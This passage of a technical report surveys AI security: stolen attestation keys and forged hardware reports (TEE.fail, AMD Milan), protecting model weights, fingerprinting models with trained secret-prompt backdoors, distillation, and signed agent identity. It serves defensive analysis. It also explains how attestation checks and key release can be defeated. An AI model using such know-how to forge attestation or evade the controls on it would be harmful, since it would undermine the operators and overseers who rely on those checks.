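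The researchers used a security protocol checker to prove that a dishonest operator could not produce a false attestation. The proof assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works as described and excludes physical attacks. Anyone who got hold of an Intel attestation key could sign a test score for a model that had never taken the test.

### TEE.fail

That assumption had already failed in the laboratory. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small security company announced TEE.fail, an attack that recovered keys by watching the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The team had physical access to the server and controlled its operating system, as a server's owner would. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000, much of it second-hand, and that a hobbyist could assemble it. Earlier researchers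 had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

The attack worked because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value. An observer can therefore recognise repeats without decrypting anything, and the repeats can reveal a key. Intel's earlier design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it protected at most 512 MB of memory. Extending protection to a terabyte meant giving up some of the old safeguards.

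On Intel machines, the researchers obtained the key that Intel certifies for each processor, which is used to authenticate all the machine's attestation reports. They could then forge any report. The machines had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so even a verifier who required the latest security fixes would have accepted the forgeries. On AMD's newest processors, the researchers recovered a signing key belonging to a program inside the virtual machine, but they did not report taking AMD's own attestation key.

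The attack also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, although nobody stole an NVIDIA key. The GPU's report does not show which computer the GPU is in. The team presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own, and forged an Intel report for the virtual machine that was supposed to have checked the GPU report. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation this way while running with no protection.

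Intel told the researchers that no update could change how existing processors encrypt memory, so the remedies restrict which machines a verifier trusts. The verifier can require evidence that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors on a list of those it knows to be in one.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer device that interferes with memory rather than only observing it. The small, low-cost board makes some of a server's writes to memory disappear, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the old data was correctly encrypted too. The attack can interfere with confidential virtual machines on both Intel and AMD servers, and on Intel servers it can also forge attestation reports. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the board works at the memory's normal speed, which makes it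 harder to notice.

### How AMD's versioned keys work

Firmware flaws are common, so AMD designed its attestation system to recover from them. Each chip derives the key it uses to sign reports from a root secret and its firmware version. A thief who exploits a flaw in old firmware should get only the key for that version.

For example, a toy chip might have four firmware versions and a root secret of 5. It computes each older version's secret by squaring the next newer version's secret and taking the remainder after dividing by 77.

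| Firmware version | Secret |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5 (the root secret) |
| 2 | 5² = 25 |
| 1 | 25² mod 77 = 9 |
| 0 | 9² mod 77 = 4 |

When the chip starts, permanent code inside it reads the root secret, does the squaring, gives the firmware only the number for its own version and locks the root secret away. Firmware version 1 receives 9. A thief who uses a flaw in version 1 to steal the 9 can square it to get the 4 for version 0. To get the 25 for version 2, they would need to find the right square root of 9 modulo 77. That is easy with numbers this small, but AMD uses a hash function that nobody can run backwards. AMD also allows version numbers up to 255 for each part of the firmware.

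AMD can therefore fix the flaw in version 2, and verifiers can stop accepting version 1. The stolen key is then useless, even if the thief reinstalls the old firmware. AMD's previous design used one fixed key per chip, so a thief could downgrade the firmware, steal the key and sign reports for any version.

A thief who gets the value from which the version secrets are calculated can work out the secret for every version, including those AMD has not yet released, so raising the minimum version has no effect.

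### The EPYC Milan result

In May 2026, Shen and Qin reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had extracted the root secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the server's software, including its stored firmware, but did not have to open the machine or buy special equipment.

Two faults made this possible. The chip's permanent code had a flaw in how it decrypted firmware, which let the researchers run their own code on the security processor. AMD had also blocked software from reading the root secret after start-up, but not from writing to the part of the chip that stores it. The researchers showed that someone who could write there could recover the secret and then forge a valid report for any firmware version.

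Other researchers had extracted such secrets in 2021 by interfering with the chip's power supply. The new attack matters more because it needs only software, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect against an operator with complete control of the server's software.

Each chip has a different secret, so a thief can forge reports only for a chip they have broken into. But a thief could still buy a used Milan server, extract its secret, and forge reports that would pass any verifier that accepts all genuine Milan processors. The result does not show that AMD's later processors have the same weakness.

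### AMD's response

In its notice on the first of the two faults, *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), AMD says this is a legacy attack that it fixed in 2021 and that is impossible on later firmware. AMD has not announced a fix for the second fault. Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply of 29 April, in which an internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" because the attacker must first exploit the old flaw.

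This reply is hard to reconcile with the purpose of versioned keys. The permanent code cannot refuse old firmware, so an operator can reinstall the vulnerable version. AMD's design was supposed to make this harmless by ensuring that old firmware could never produce a new version's key. The 2021 fix protects a machine whose operator keeps it up to date, but customers use attestation so that they do not have to rely on the operator.

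Shen and Qin recommend blocking writes to the root secret in hardware. They also suggest making the signing key depend on the exact contents of the firmware, so that a modified version would get a different key. That would stop one of their two methods, but AMD could no longer produce reports for older versions, which it does now to keep attestation working during updates. Most of these changes would come too late for Milan processors already in use, so a cautious customer could refuse Milan servers.

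Another recent attack forges AMD reports without any equipment. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how a malicious hypervisor can interfere with the security processor's start-up checks so that they pass even though important memory protections are missing. The attacker can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge valid attestation reports. The paper describes no key theft, so the chip presumably signs the forged reports. If so, AMD should fix the underlying fault rather than revoke the chip's certificate, because the key is still secret.

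### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's position unchanged, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said that AMD planned no fix. However, in late 2025 AMD did issue fixes for another attack outside its threat model, which it describes in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

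There are good reasons to exclude some attacks from the design's guarantees. Large cloud companies have guards, cameras and biometric locks, and an employee who attached a strange device to a server would risk being noticed. No chip can resist an attacker with unlimited time and equipment. Asad and colleagues argue that the recent attacks confirm that the guarantees should exclude physical threats.

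But they also point out that the company that runs the hypervisor usually owns the building, so customers must distrust it as the hypervisor's operator while trusting it as the building's owner. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against.

The stronger objection is that guarding one's own servers does not help if the attacker can use a different one. Someone can buy a server, extract its key at home and use that key to forge an attestation report that looks the same as one from a guarded data centre. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual makes this point in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and adds that Google signs nothing to show that an ordinary confidential virtual machine is running in a Google building. Microsoft's Azure provides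 such a signature, but makes other parts of the process harder to check.

Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement from a company that it controls a particular processor. A verifier could then require both a valid attestation report and an endorsement from a company it trusts. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Intel had not released the necessary tools and AMD had announced nothing similar. A group of blockchain projects has started an alternative called Proof of Cloud, in which people inspect servers and confirm who holds them, but this is slow because someone has to check each processor.

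The blockchain networks that relied most heavily on attestation have mostly stopped relying on it alone. Several had let any computer join if it could produce a valid report. According to the same post, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had further entry checks or added them. An AI developer that rents servers from a large cloud company is in a better position because it knows where the servers should be, but it still needs a way to confirm that a report came from one of them.

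### Keystone's device key

A thief may not need to attack the hardware at all if the manufacturer keeps another copy of the key. Keystone makes hardware wallets, small devices that hold the keys to people's cryptocurrency. To check that a device is genuine, its owner scans a code on Keystone's website, and the device decrypts it with a key that the company installed at the factory. (This is not strictly a signing key, but it serves the same purpose as an attestation key.)

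On 20 October 2026, Keystone found that an intruder had gained access to its website, and on 26 October it announced that the intruder had obtained this key. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that the intruder got in through a flaw in a monitoring tool on the site. Keystone has not said where it stored the key. Anyone with a copy of it could build counterfeit devices that pass the check and steal their buyers' money, though the company had reported no counterfeits or thefts.

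Existing devices cannot switch to a new key because Keystone wrote the old one into memory that accepts data only once, which also prevents an attacker from changing it. Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 unsold devices and use a new key for all future ones.

Keystone could not so easily recall the devices it had already sold. It told customers that they could trust a device delivered before 20 October if it passed the check, but that anyone who received one with the old key after that date should ask the company to confirm it was genuine. Like a revocation date for a stolen code-signing key, this cut-off may be later than the theft. Keystone discovered the intrusion on 20 October but has not said when it began. If the intruder had the key weeks earlier, a counterfeit could have reached a customer before the cut-off.

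### Revoking a key inside hardware

A software publisher whose signing key is stolen can get a new key and sign its programs again, but a secret that the manufacturer burned into a processor cannot be replaced. If the processor's certificates are revoked, it still works but can no longer prove that it is trustworthy, and that proof is most of what a customer pays for in a confidential server.

| Stolen secret | What a thief can fake | Can existing hardware recover? | What verifiers can do |
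|---|---|---|---|
| Intel certification key (TEE.fail) | Any Intel report in that processor's name | Partly, since a reset gives it a new identity | Accept only processors in known locations |
| AMD Milan root secret | Reports from that chip for any firmware version | No | Reject the chip, or all Milan chips |
| Keystone device key | Any number of devices | No | Distrust devices with the old key delivered after the cut-off |

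Intel's reset works only with an ownership endorsement. The reset changes the processor's identity number, so a verifier that requires an endorsement of the new number will reject reports forged under the old one. The reset does not repair the memory encryption, so someone who still has physical access could steal a key again.

AMD and NVIDIA give each chip its own key, so in principle they can revoke one stolen key without affecting anyone else. Keystone had to deal with every device at once because they shared a key. But a chip's key can be revoked only if somebody knows which chip it is. Antivirus companies find stolen code-signing keys by collecting malware that carries the signatures, while a forged attestation report may go only to the verifier it is meant to deceive, who has no reason to think anything is wrong. The server's owner is also unlikely to report the theft if the thief bought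 the server to extract the key.

Without that knowledge, the manufacturer can revoke a whole generation of chips or none of it. Revoking all Milan processors would stop every forged Milan report, but would also cut off customers whose chips nobody has attacked. A list of approved chips avoids this choice, since a key from an unlisted server is useless however the thief got it. However, AMD lets cloud companies use an alternative signing key whose certificate does not identify the individual chip. This stops outsiders from tracking the companies' hardware, but also stops customers from checking a report against such a list.

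A stolen key is also harder to deal with when reports are kept for a long time. A verifier that demands a new report before each connection can stop accepting a revoked key, because no old signatures need to remain valid. But a regulator might keep attested records of a model's training or test scores for years. Anyone who extracts the processor's key in the meantime can produce a false record that looks as old as the genuine one. To tell the two apart, the regulator would need a trusted timestamp on the genuine record and the date of the theft.

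## Stolen weights: what signing and attestation can do about copying

Once a theft is known, verifiers can reject reports signed with a stolen attestation key, and computers can refuse programs signed with a stolen code-signing key. Neither remedy works for stolen weights, because the thief can use them without anyone else accepting them.

### Why revocation doesn't reach stolen weights

Revocation limits the harm from a stolen key only under certain conditions, and hardly any of them hold for weights.

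| Condition | Stolen signing key | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| The thief needs someone else's computer to accept something | True, since a signature does nothing until a computer accepts it | False, since the thief can run the model on their own hardware |
| That computer checks whether the owner has withdrawn approval | Often true, though the Windows kernel did not check | False, since the thief chooses the software |
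| The owner can announce the withdrawal | True, once the owner learns of the theft | True, but only computers that check will notice |
| Withdrawal makes the stolen item useless | Largely true, if the revocation date is early enough | False, since the model runs as before |

The main public study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024). According to RAND, a thief with the weights and enough computing power needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) to run the model, and might be able to work that out from the weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

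Signing the weights can help a thief slightly, because a thief who also takes the signature file can use it to confirm that the copy is complete. The toy model's weights, 12, 7 and 20, hash to 6, and so does a perfect copy on any computer. A copy missing the last byte would hash to 19 and fail the signature check.

A thief who lacks the signing key still can't pass off an altered model as the developer's release to anyone who checks signatures. A model-sharing site could also refuse to host any file whose hash matches that of a stolen file. But a compressed copy has a different hash, and the site can't control copies people already have.

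### Known leaks, and incidents that were not leaks

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA model online for anyone to download, shortly after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024 an unreleased model from Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said an employee of an early customer had posted a compressed, watermarked copy.

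Signatures would not have prevented either leak. In Mistral's case, and apparently in Meta's, people with legitimate access leaked the weights. Encryption might have helped if the recipients could have run the models on approved machines without having a readable copy.

In other incidents, people use a model without authorisation but don't steal its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program use a model over the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. Nobody accessed the weights, according to *Anthropic's August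 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's own account on the security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic could cut off the contractors because the model had stayed on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled.

### Encrypted weights with attested key release

A thief who copies encrypted weights can't run them without the decryption key, and the developer can restrict that key to machines that pass hardware attestation.

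*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Intel and Manifold Labs. The system is meant to keep customers' data and weights secret from the anonymous owners who rent out the servers, which have Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs.

1. Manifold copies a standard disk image for a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the copy with a new random key.
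2. It calculates the launch measurement that the machine should produce. It stores this with the disk key in a key broker, a service that decides when to release keys.
3. The server's owner downloads the image and starts it. A small program, which runs while the disk is still locked, asks the Intel processor for an attestation report.
4. The broker sends the report to Intel's online verification service and compares the launch measurement with the one on file.
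5. If both checks pass, the broker releases the key in a form that only that virtual machine can use, and the program unlocks the disk.
6. About every 72 minutes, the machine must attest itself and its GPUs again. A machine that fails gets no new work.

If the owner tampers with the start-up software, the disk stays locked. The broker also ties each virtual machine to the internet address from which it first requested a key. This makes it harder to move the disk to another site, but an internet address does not identify a particular machine.

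The design protects the weights from the server's owner, but not necessarily from the people who administer the virtual machine. A Kubernetes administrator, for example, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read what is there. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the key to the AI application rather than to the whole virtual machine. The system first attests the processor and the GPU, then hashes the running application and releases the key only if the user has approved that hash. It also turns off the operating system's memory dumps, because an administrator could find the key in one.

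### Who must be trusted

With attested key release, the weights' owner does not have to trust the server's owner with a readable copy, but still depends on Intel and NVIDIA to make sound chips and protect their root keys, and on Intel to verify reports honestly. In Manifold's system, the weights' owner must also trust Manifold, because it prepares the disk image and runs the broker. Someone who took over the broker could release keys to any machine without attacking the hardware.

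RAND sets stricter conditions for using a trusted execution environment (TEE) to protect weights:

- The TEE must resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only audited, signed code, which outputs the model's response and nothing else.

Manifold's design does not meet the condition on keys, because the broker holds a copy of each key. Keeping the keys inside the TEE would remove the broker as a target, but a developer with thousands of servers would then have to encrypt a separate copy of the weights for each one. No GPU met the condition on physical attacks in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that manufacturers still exclude physical attacks from the threats their AI chips are meant to withstand.

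Code signing helps keep weights secret if the machine refuses to run unsigned programs, because an intruder then can't simply install one that copies the weights. The protection is only as good as the process for deciding what to sign, which failed at SolarWinds and in Microsoft's Artifact Signing service.

### Performance costs

Early measurements suggested that this protection slowed computation substantially, but newer ones indicate a much smaller slowdown. Schambach and colleagues measured it on NVIDIA's H200 chip, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* gives figures for the newer B200.

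| Work | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with 8 billion weights, one request at a time | One H200 | 62.8% |
| The same, 64 requests at a time | One H200 | 35.0% |
| Running a model with well-tuned software | One B200 | Under 1% |
| Running a model with 229 billion weights, well-tuned software | Four B200s | About 1.5% |
| The same | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Training a model | Eight B200s | 10% to 13% |

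Much of the difference probably comes from software. A processor controls a GPU by sending it many small commands, and the protected mode encrypts each one. On the B200, this raised the time needed to send a command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A test program that sent about 181 separate commands for each step of text generation took 2.4 times as long in protected mode. When it sent the same work as a single package, protected mode added only 4% to the time. Standard software with unsuitable settings still lost 30% to 40% of its performance on the B200, close to the better of the H200 results.

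Training has more overhead because the GPUs constantly exchange data, which the protected mode also encrypts. Packaging commands better does not reduce this overhead.

The B200 study comes from Confidential.ai, a company with a commercial interest in reporting little slowdown. Its method was careful, though, because it ran the same work on the same machine and changed only whether the protection was on. It did not measure how long attestation or start-up takes. Schambach and colleagues found that releasing the key to the application instead of the virtual machine added no measurable slowdown, so almost all the H200 slowdown came from the protected mode.

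### What happens if an attestation key is stolen

The broker relies on the attestation report because it can't inspect the machine that sent it. Someone who has extracted an Intel processor's certification key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could forge a report with the right measurement. The broker would then release the decryption key to an unprotected computer, whose owner could keep the decrypted weights permanently.

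Revoking the processor's certificate at that point would stop the broker from sending it more keys, but would not take back the key it had already received. The 72-minute checks have the same limitation, since they can only stop a machine from getting new work. Re-encrypting the weights with a new key would protect only copies the thief did not already have. Manifold gives each machine its own disk key, which limits the damage if the disks hold different data, but a thief needs only one key if every disk holds the same model.

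Attested release therefore protects the weights only until the broker first sends a key to the wrong machine. Schambach and colleagues assume an attacker who can probe a server's memory, and say their system withstands this. TEE.fail showed that it does not on the kind of Intel machine its researchers attacked.

Releasing keys only to processors in known, guarded buildings would reduce the risk, but it would defeat the purpose of Manifold's network, which accepts hardware from anonymous owners. Those owners also have the physical access that TEE.fail requires.

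### RAND's security levels

Weights also need protection from thieves who bypass the attestation system. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and used their answers to define five security levels. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second login factor for sensitive accounts |
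| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights stored only on servers, in encrypted form |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A network completely isolated from the outside world |

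The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously slow a top-priority state operation. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, though RAND considered it not yet ready for production use in mid-2024. For SL4, RAND also asks that all software meet SLSA Level 3, which requires isolated builds.

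RAND judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and recommended developing a device like a hardware security module (HSM) for AI. The device would hold the weights, run the model and let out only the results.

Thiergart and colleagues' paper is the first draft of a standard for SL5, written by a non-profit task force with advisers from AI companies and government. The task force assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

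In the draft, weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of a network that itself has no outside connections. The chips there run only signed code and keep their keys in hardware that the host computer can't read. According to the draft, current chips cannot stop someone from combining approved operations to leak data. Signing each program separately does not solve this, because the leak comes from the combination.

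### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than keys, which makes them easier to guard in one respect. A limit on outgoing data can make copying them take years, even if nobody notices the attempt.

For SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits the total data leaving a protected site each year to a small share of the weights' size, such as 5%. For a two-terabyte model, that would be 100 GB a year, so copying all the weights would take 20 years. But a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at most a tenth of the full size. The thief would then need only two years, and 20 years of protection would require a limit of 10 GB a year.

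Such limits are hard to reconcile with running a popular service. A limit of 100 GB a year allows an average of about 3,200 bytes, or roughly 800 tokens of text, a second, which might be enough for a research group but not for a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the limits. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

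Thiergart and colleagues avoid much of the conflict by focusing on models that a company uses mainly for its own research. Staff would use encrypted physical media to move anything larger than the limit allows. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that this could make training a single model across several sites infeasible.

A data limit protects only large secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the methods companies use to build models, and notes that a person can reveal some of those methods in a short conversation.

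### Insiders

Signatures and encryption offer little protection against employees whose jobs require access to the weights. For SL3, RAND would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a data-limited connection, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Some of its experts thought that was too many and wanted the number in the low tens.

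The SL5 draft requires two people to be present for unescorted access to the most sensitive areas. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help.

Practice may lag well behind these plans. Lisa Thiergart, the SL5 draft's lead author, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2 and above.

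### Anthropic's commitments

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the measures the company planned in 2024 for ASL-3, its current security standard. Employees would need a colleague's approval and a hardware login device to access weights, and their access would be temporary. Software packages would need build provenance. The company would also plant fake weights that set off an alarm when opened. RAND recommends this too, but notes that many experts think such traps don't work.

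In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the standard covers, days before first applying it to a model. The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders and everyone working under a state's influence.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls, according to ai.rud.is. They include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that computers run only approved programs. The public version removes caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't judge how well any one control works. Anthropic says the controls are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, and that no frontier developer can currently stop states with novel methods of attack. In RAND's terms, the controls roughly meet SL3 for outside attackers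 but not for insiders.

Some critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own security standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the "corporate espionage teams" in that standard must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are also major cloud providers. Attested key release is designed for cases where the cloud provider might be the attacker, but the provider's staff can still get physical access to the servers.

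Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy recommends SL4 for the industry, along with protection against insiders, including the chief executive. Six months later, he complained in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's own weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3" (thezvi, 2026).

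Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes more ambitious work. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main systems under extreme security rules, mostly to find out how much the rules would slow its staff. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, and set July 2027 as the target for a broad set of security improvements.

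Anthropic also built a prototype that checks whether replies come from a particular set of weights, mainly to detect tampering. While developing it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. The prototype could also make it harder to copy weights through a public service, where a strict data limit is impractical, because stolen data disguised as a model's replies might fail the check.

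### Fingerprints and watermarks

After a theft, a developer may want to show that someone else is running a copy of its model. A signed and timestamped list of hashes is good evidence that the developer had those exact files by a certain date, but the hashes won't match a copy that someone has compressed or trained further. A fingerprint is a test that should still identify the model after such changes. An identifying mark that the developer builds in deliberately is often called a watermark.

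Some fingerprinting methods compare the models' weights or internal activity, so the investigator needs the suspected copy's files. Others need only the copy's answers, including one that Jiashu Xu and colleagues described in 2024. In their method, the developer trains the model to give odd, fixed answers to secret prompts, which is essentially a harmless backdoor.

Suppose a developer has 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model would give the expected answer to each one 1% of the time. If the suspected copy gives five of the 20 expected answers, the probability of at least that many matches by chance is about 1 in 730,000, provided the answers are independent. The evidence is strong even though further training has apparently erased most of the fingerprint.

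The developer must also show that it chose the prompts beforehand. Otherwise it could question a rival's model, collect some unusual answers and claim them as its own fingerprint. It can show the timing by getting a trusted timestamp on a hash of the list of prompts before releasing the model.

Fingerprints are less reliable against a determined thief. Most tests of them have involved ordinary changes, such as further training, by people who were not trying to remove the mark. In 2025 Anshul Nasery and colleagues designed attacks that defeated all ten of the recent schemes they targeted while keeping the models useful. So although a match is good evidence of copying, the lack of one is only weak evidence that a model is original. Investigators also can't test a model that a thief runs in private. Nor did a watermark stop people from downloading and running the leaked Mistral model.

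### Distillation

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Signing and encryption can't prevent this, because the answers have to reach customers in readable form. Anthropic has accused several Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of distillation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

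Anthropic considers a distillation attack successful if someone collects roughly 10,000 or more exchanges and uses them to make a model measurably better at high-risk tasks. Its main defence is to show customers summaries of the model's reasoning, since the full reasoning would teach another model more. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on exchanges from its own service. The defences clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them. It also expects that closing off distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

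## Agent identity: what a signed agent proves

The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission needed only an API key, which worked for anyone who had it. AI agents use similar keys when they shop, make bookings or write code for people. Website operators may want better evidence of where an agent's request came from, and several groups are developing ways for agents to provide it.

### Five questions about an agent

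Agent provenance can be split into five questions:

1. *Operator*: who runs the agent?
2. *Software*: which program is it?
3. *Model*: which AI model makes its decisions?
4. *Authority*: who authorised this particular action?
5. *Record*: what will show afterwards what the agent did?

Many agents currently provide no evidence on any of them, because people give the agent their own password. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes this as a common pattern. The agent then looks like an ordinary customer to a shop, which records the agent's actions as the customer's.

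### Signed agent cards

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google released in April 2025, lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports that the project froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in August.

An agent advertises itself with an agent card, a small file at a standard address on its operator's website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give the agent's name, description, version, skills and connection details, but a signature is optional. To sign a card, the publisher's software first puts the fields in a fixed order with standard spacing, so that every computer hashes the same bytes. The recipient can fetch the public key from an address given with the signature, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation.

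As with a model signature, the recipient needs an independent reason to trust the signer. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide on software company API7's site, points out that recipients need their own policy on which signers to accept and how to handle revoked keys.

Even a trusted signature covers only what the publisher chose to write. None of the card's required fields identifies the model, and signing a claim that an agent is good at booking flights doesn't verify the claim. Support for signatures is also uneven, and Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version of the card with no signature field.

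### Signed web requests

Websites can use the Web Bot Auth protocol to identify the sender of individual web requests. They have mostly recognised bots by the name a bot gives, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. With Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs its requests and includes that web address, and the website fetches the keys and checks the signature.

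The 1 September 2026 draft of *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Cloudflare and Google engineers (Meunier and Major, 2026), says a valid signature proves that someone with a key published at a particular address signed certain parts of the request. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The main benefit is that a website can tell it is dealing with the same party as last time. An operator with a bad reputation can still start again at a new address.

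The protocol lets an agent sign very little of the request. With the toy signature from the start of this report, suppose the shop's name hashes to 4, the instruction to buy to 9, and an order for one seat to 11.

- If the agent signs only the shop's name, the hash is 4 and the signature is 4^7 mod 33 = 16.
- If it signs all three, the hash is 24 and the signature is 24^7 mod 33 = 18.

Now suppose someone who has seen the request changes the order to four seats, which hashes to 14. The narrow signature still passes, because 16^3 mod 33 is 4 and the shop's name hasn't changed. The full signature fails, because 18^3 mod 33 is 24 and the altered request hashes to 27. (A real signature also covers the address of the keys and the signature's own expiry time.)

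Meunier and Major require only the narrow kind of signature, which anyone who sees it can reuse at the same website until it expires. They recommend that it expire within 24 hours. They don't require a hash of the request's contents because most bots only read pages, and hashing would slow down those that upload large files. The narrow signature is reasonable for a search engine's crawler but too weak for an agent that spends money.

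Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, had warned that this kind of signature might not be secure enough for the purpose, and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. The September draft instead keeps signatures independent of the connection, so that they remain valid when a request passes through intermediate servers, as many do.

The protocol is already in use, although it is unfinished. *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal website, reports that OpenAI signs requests from its Operator agent, that Google is experimenting with signing, and that Cloudflare, AWS and Vercel check signatures for the websites they serve. It gives April 2026 as the deadline for sending the specifications to the leadership of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. In September the protocol was still a working-group draft. *Registry and Signature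 Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a card on which operators would state their identity, their agent's purpose and how many requests to expect, so websites would again be relying on the operator's own description.

### Workload certificates and delegated tokens

Companies also need their own programs to identify one another. A workload identity system gives each running program a short-lived certificate with a name such as "ticket agent, production", so the program doesn't need a stored password. SPIFFE is an established standard for this, and one of several that NIST recommends for agents. The system can check properties of a program before issuing its certificate, so the certificate provides some evidence about the software as well as the operator.

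That evidence is useful only to someone who trusts the issuer, and an outside shop usually has no reason to. The IETF's WIMSE group is developing ways to use workload identities across several companies' systems. One of its drafts, *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026), describes how programs would sign requests to each other.

Delegated access tokens show what an agent is authorized to do. With OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, the user logs in to a service and approves a request from an app or agent. The service then issues a token with limited permissions, which the app or agent presents instead of the user's password. Permissions used to be broad, such as "make purchases". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows narrower ones, such as a purchase from one seller up to a certain price.

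Researchers have proposed identifying the agent and the user together. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggested giving each running instance of an AI system its own identifier, to which others could attach information such as safety certificates or past incidents. In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed extending OAuth with three linked tokens. One identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token records what the user has allowed the agent to do. These tokens would give a service much better evidence of the agent's authority. The agent's token could also name the model, but the service would have to trust the token's issuer to name it correctly.

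| Scheme | Operator | Software | Model | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | Yes, if the recipient knows whose key it is | As the publisher describes it | Not required | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | A web address | No | No | No | Signed requests, if the website keeps them |
| Workload certificate | Yes, to those who trust the issuer | Partly | Not usually | No | Helps to label the company's logs |
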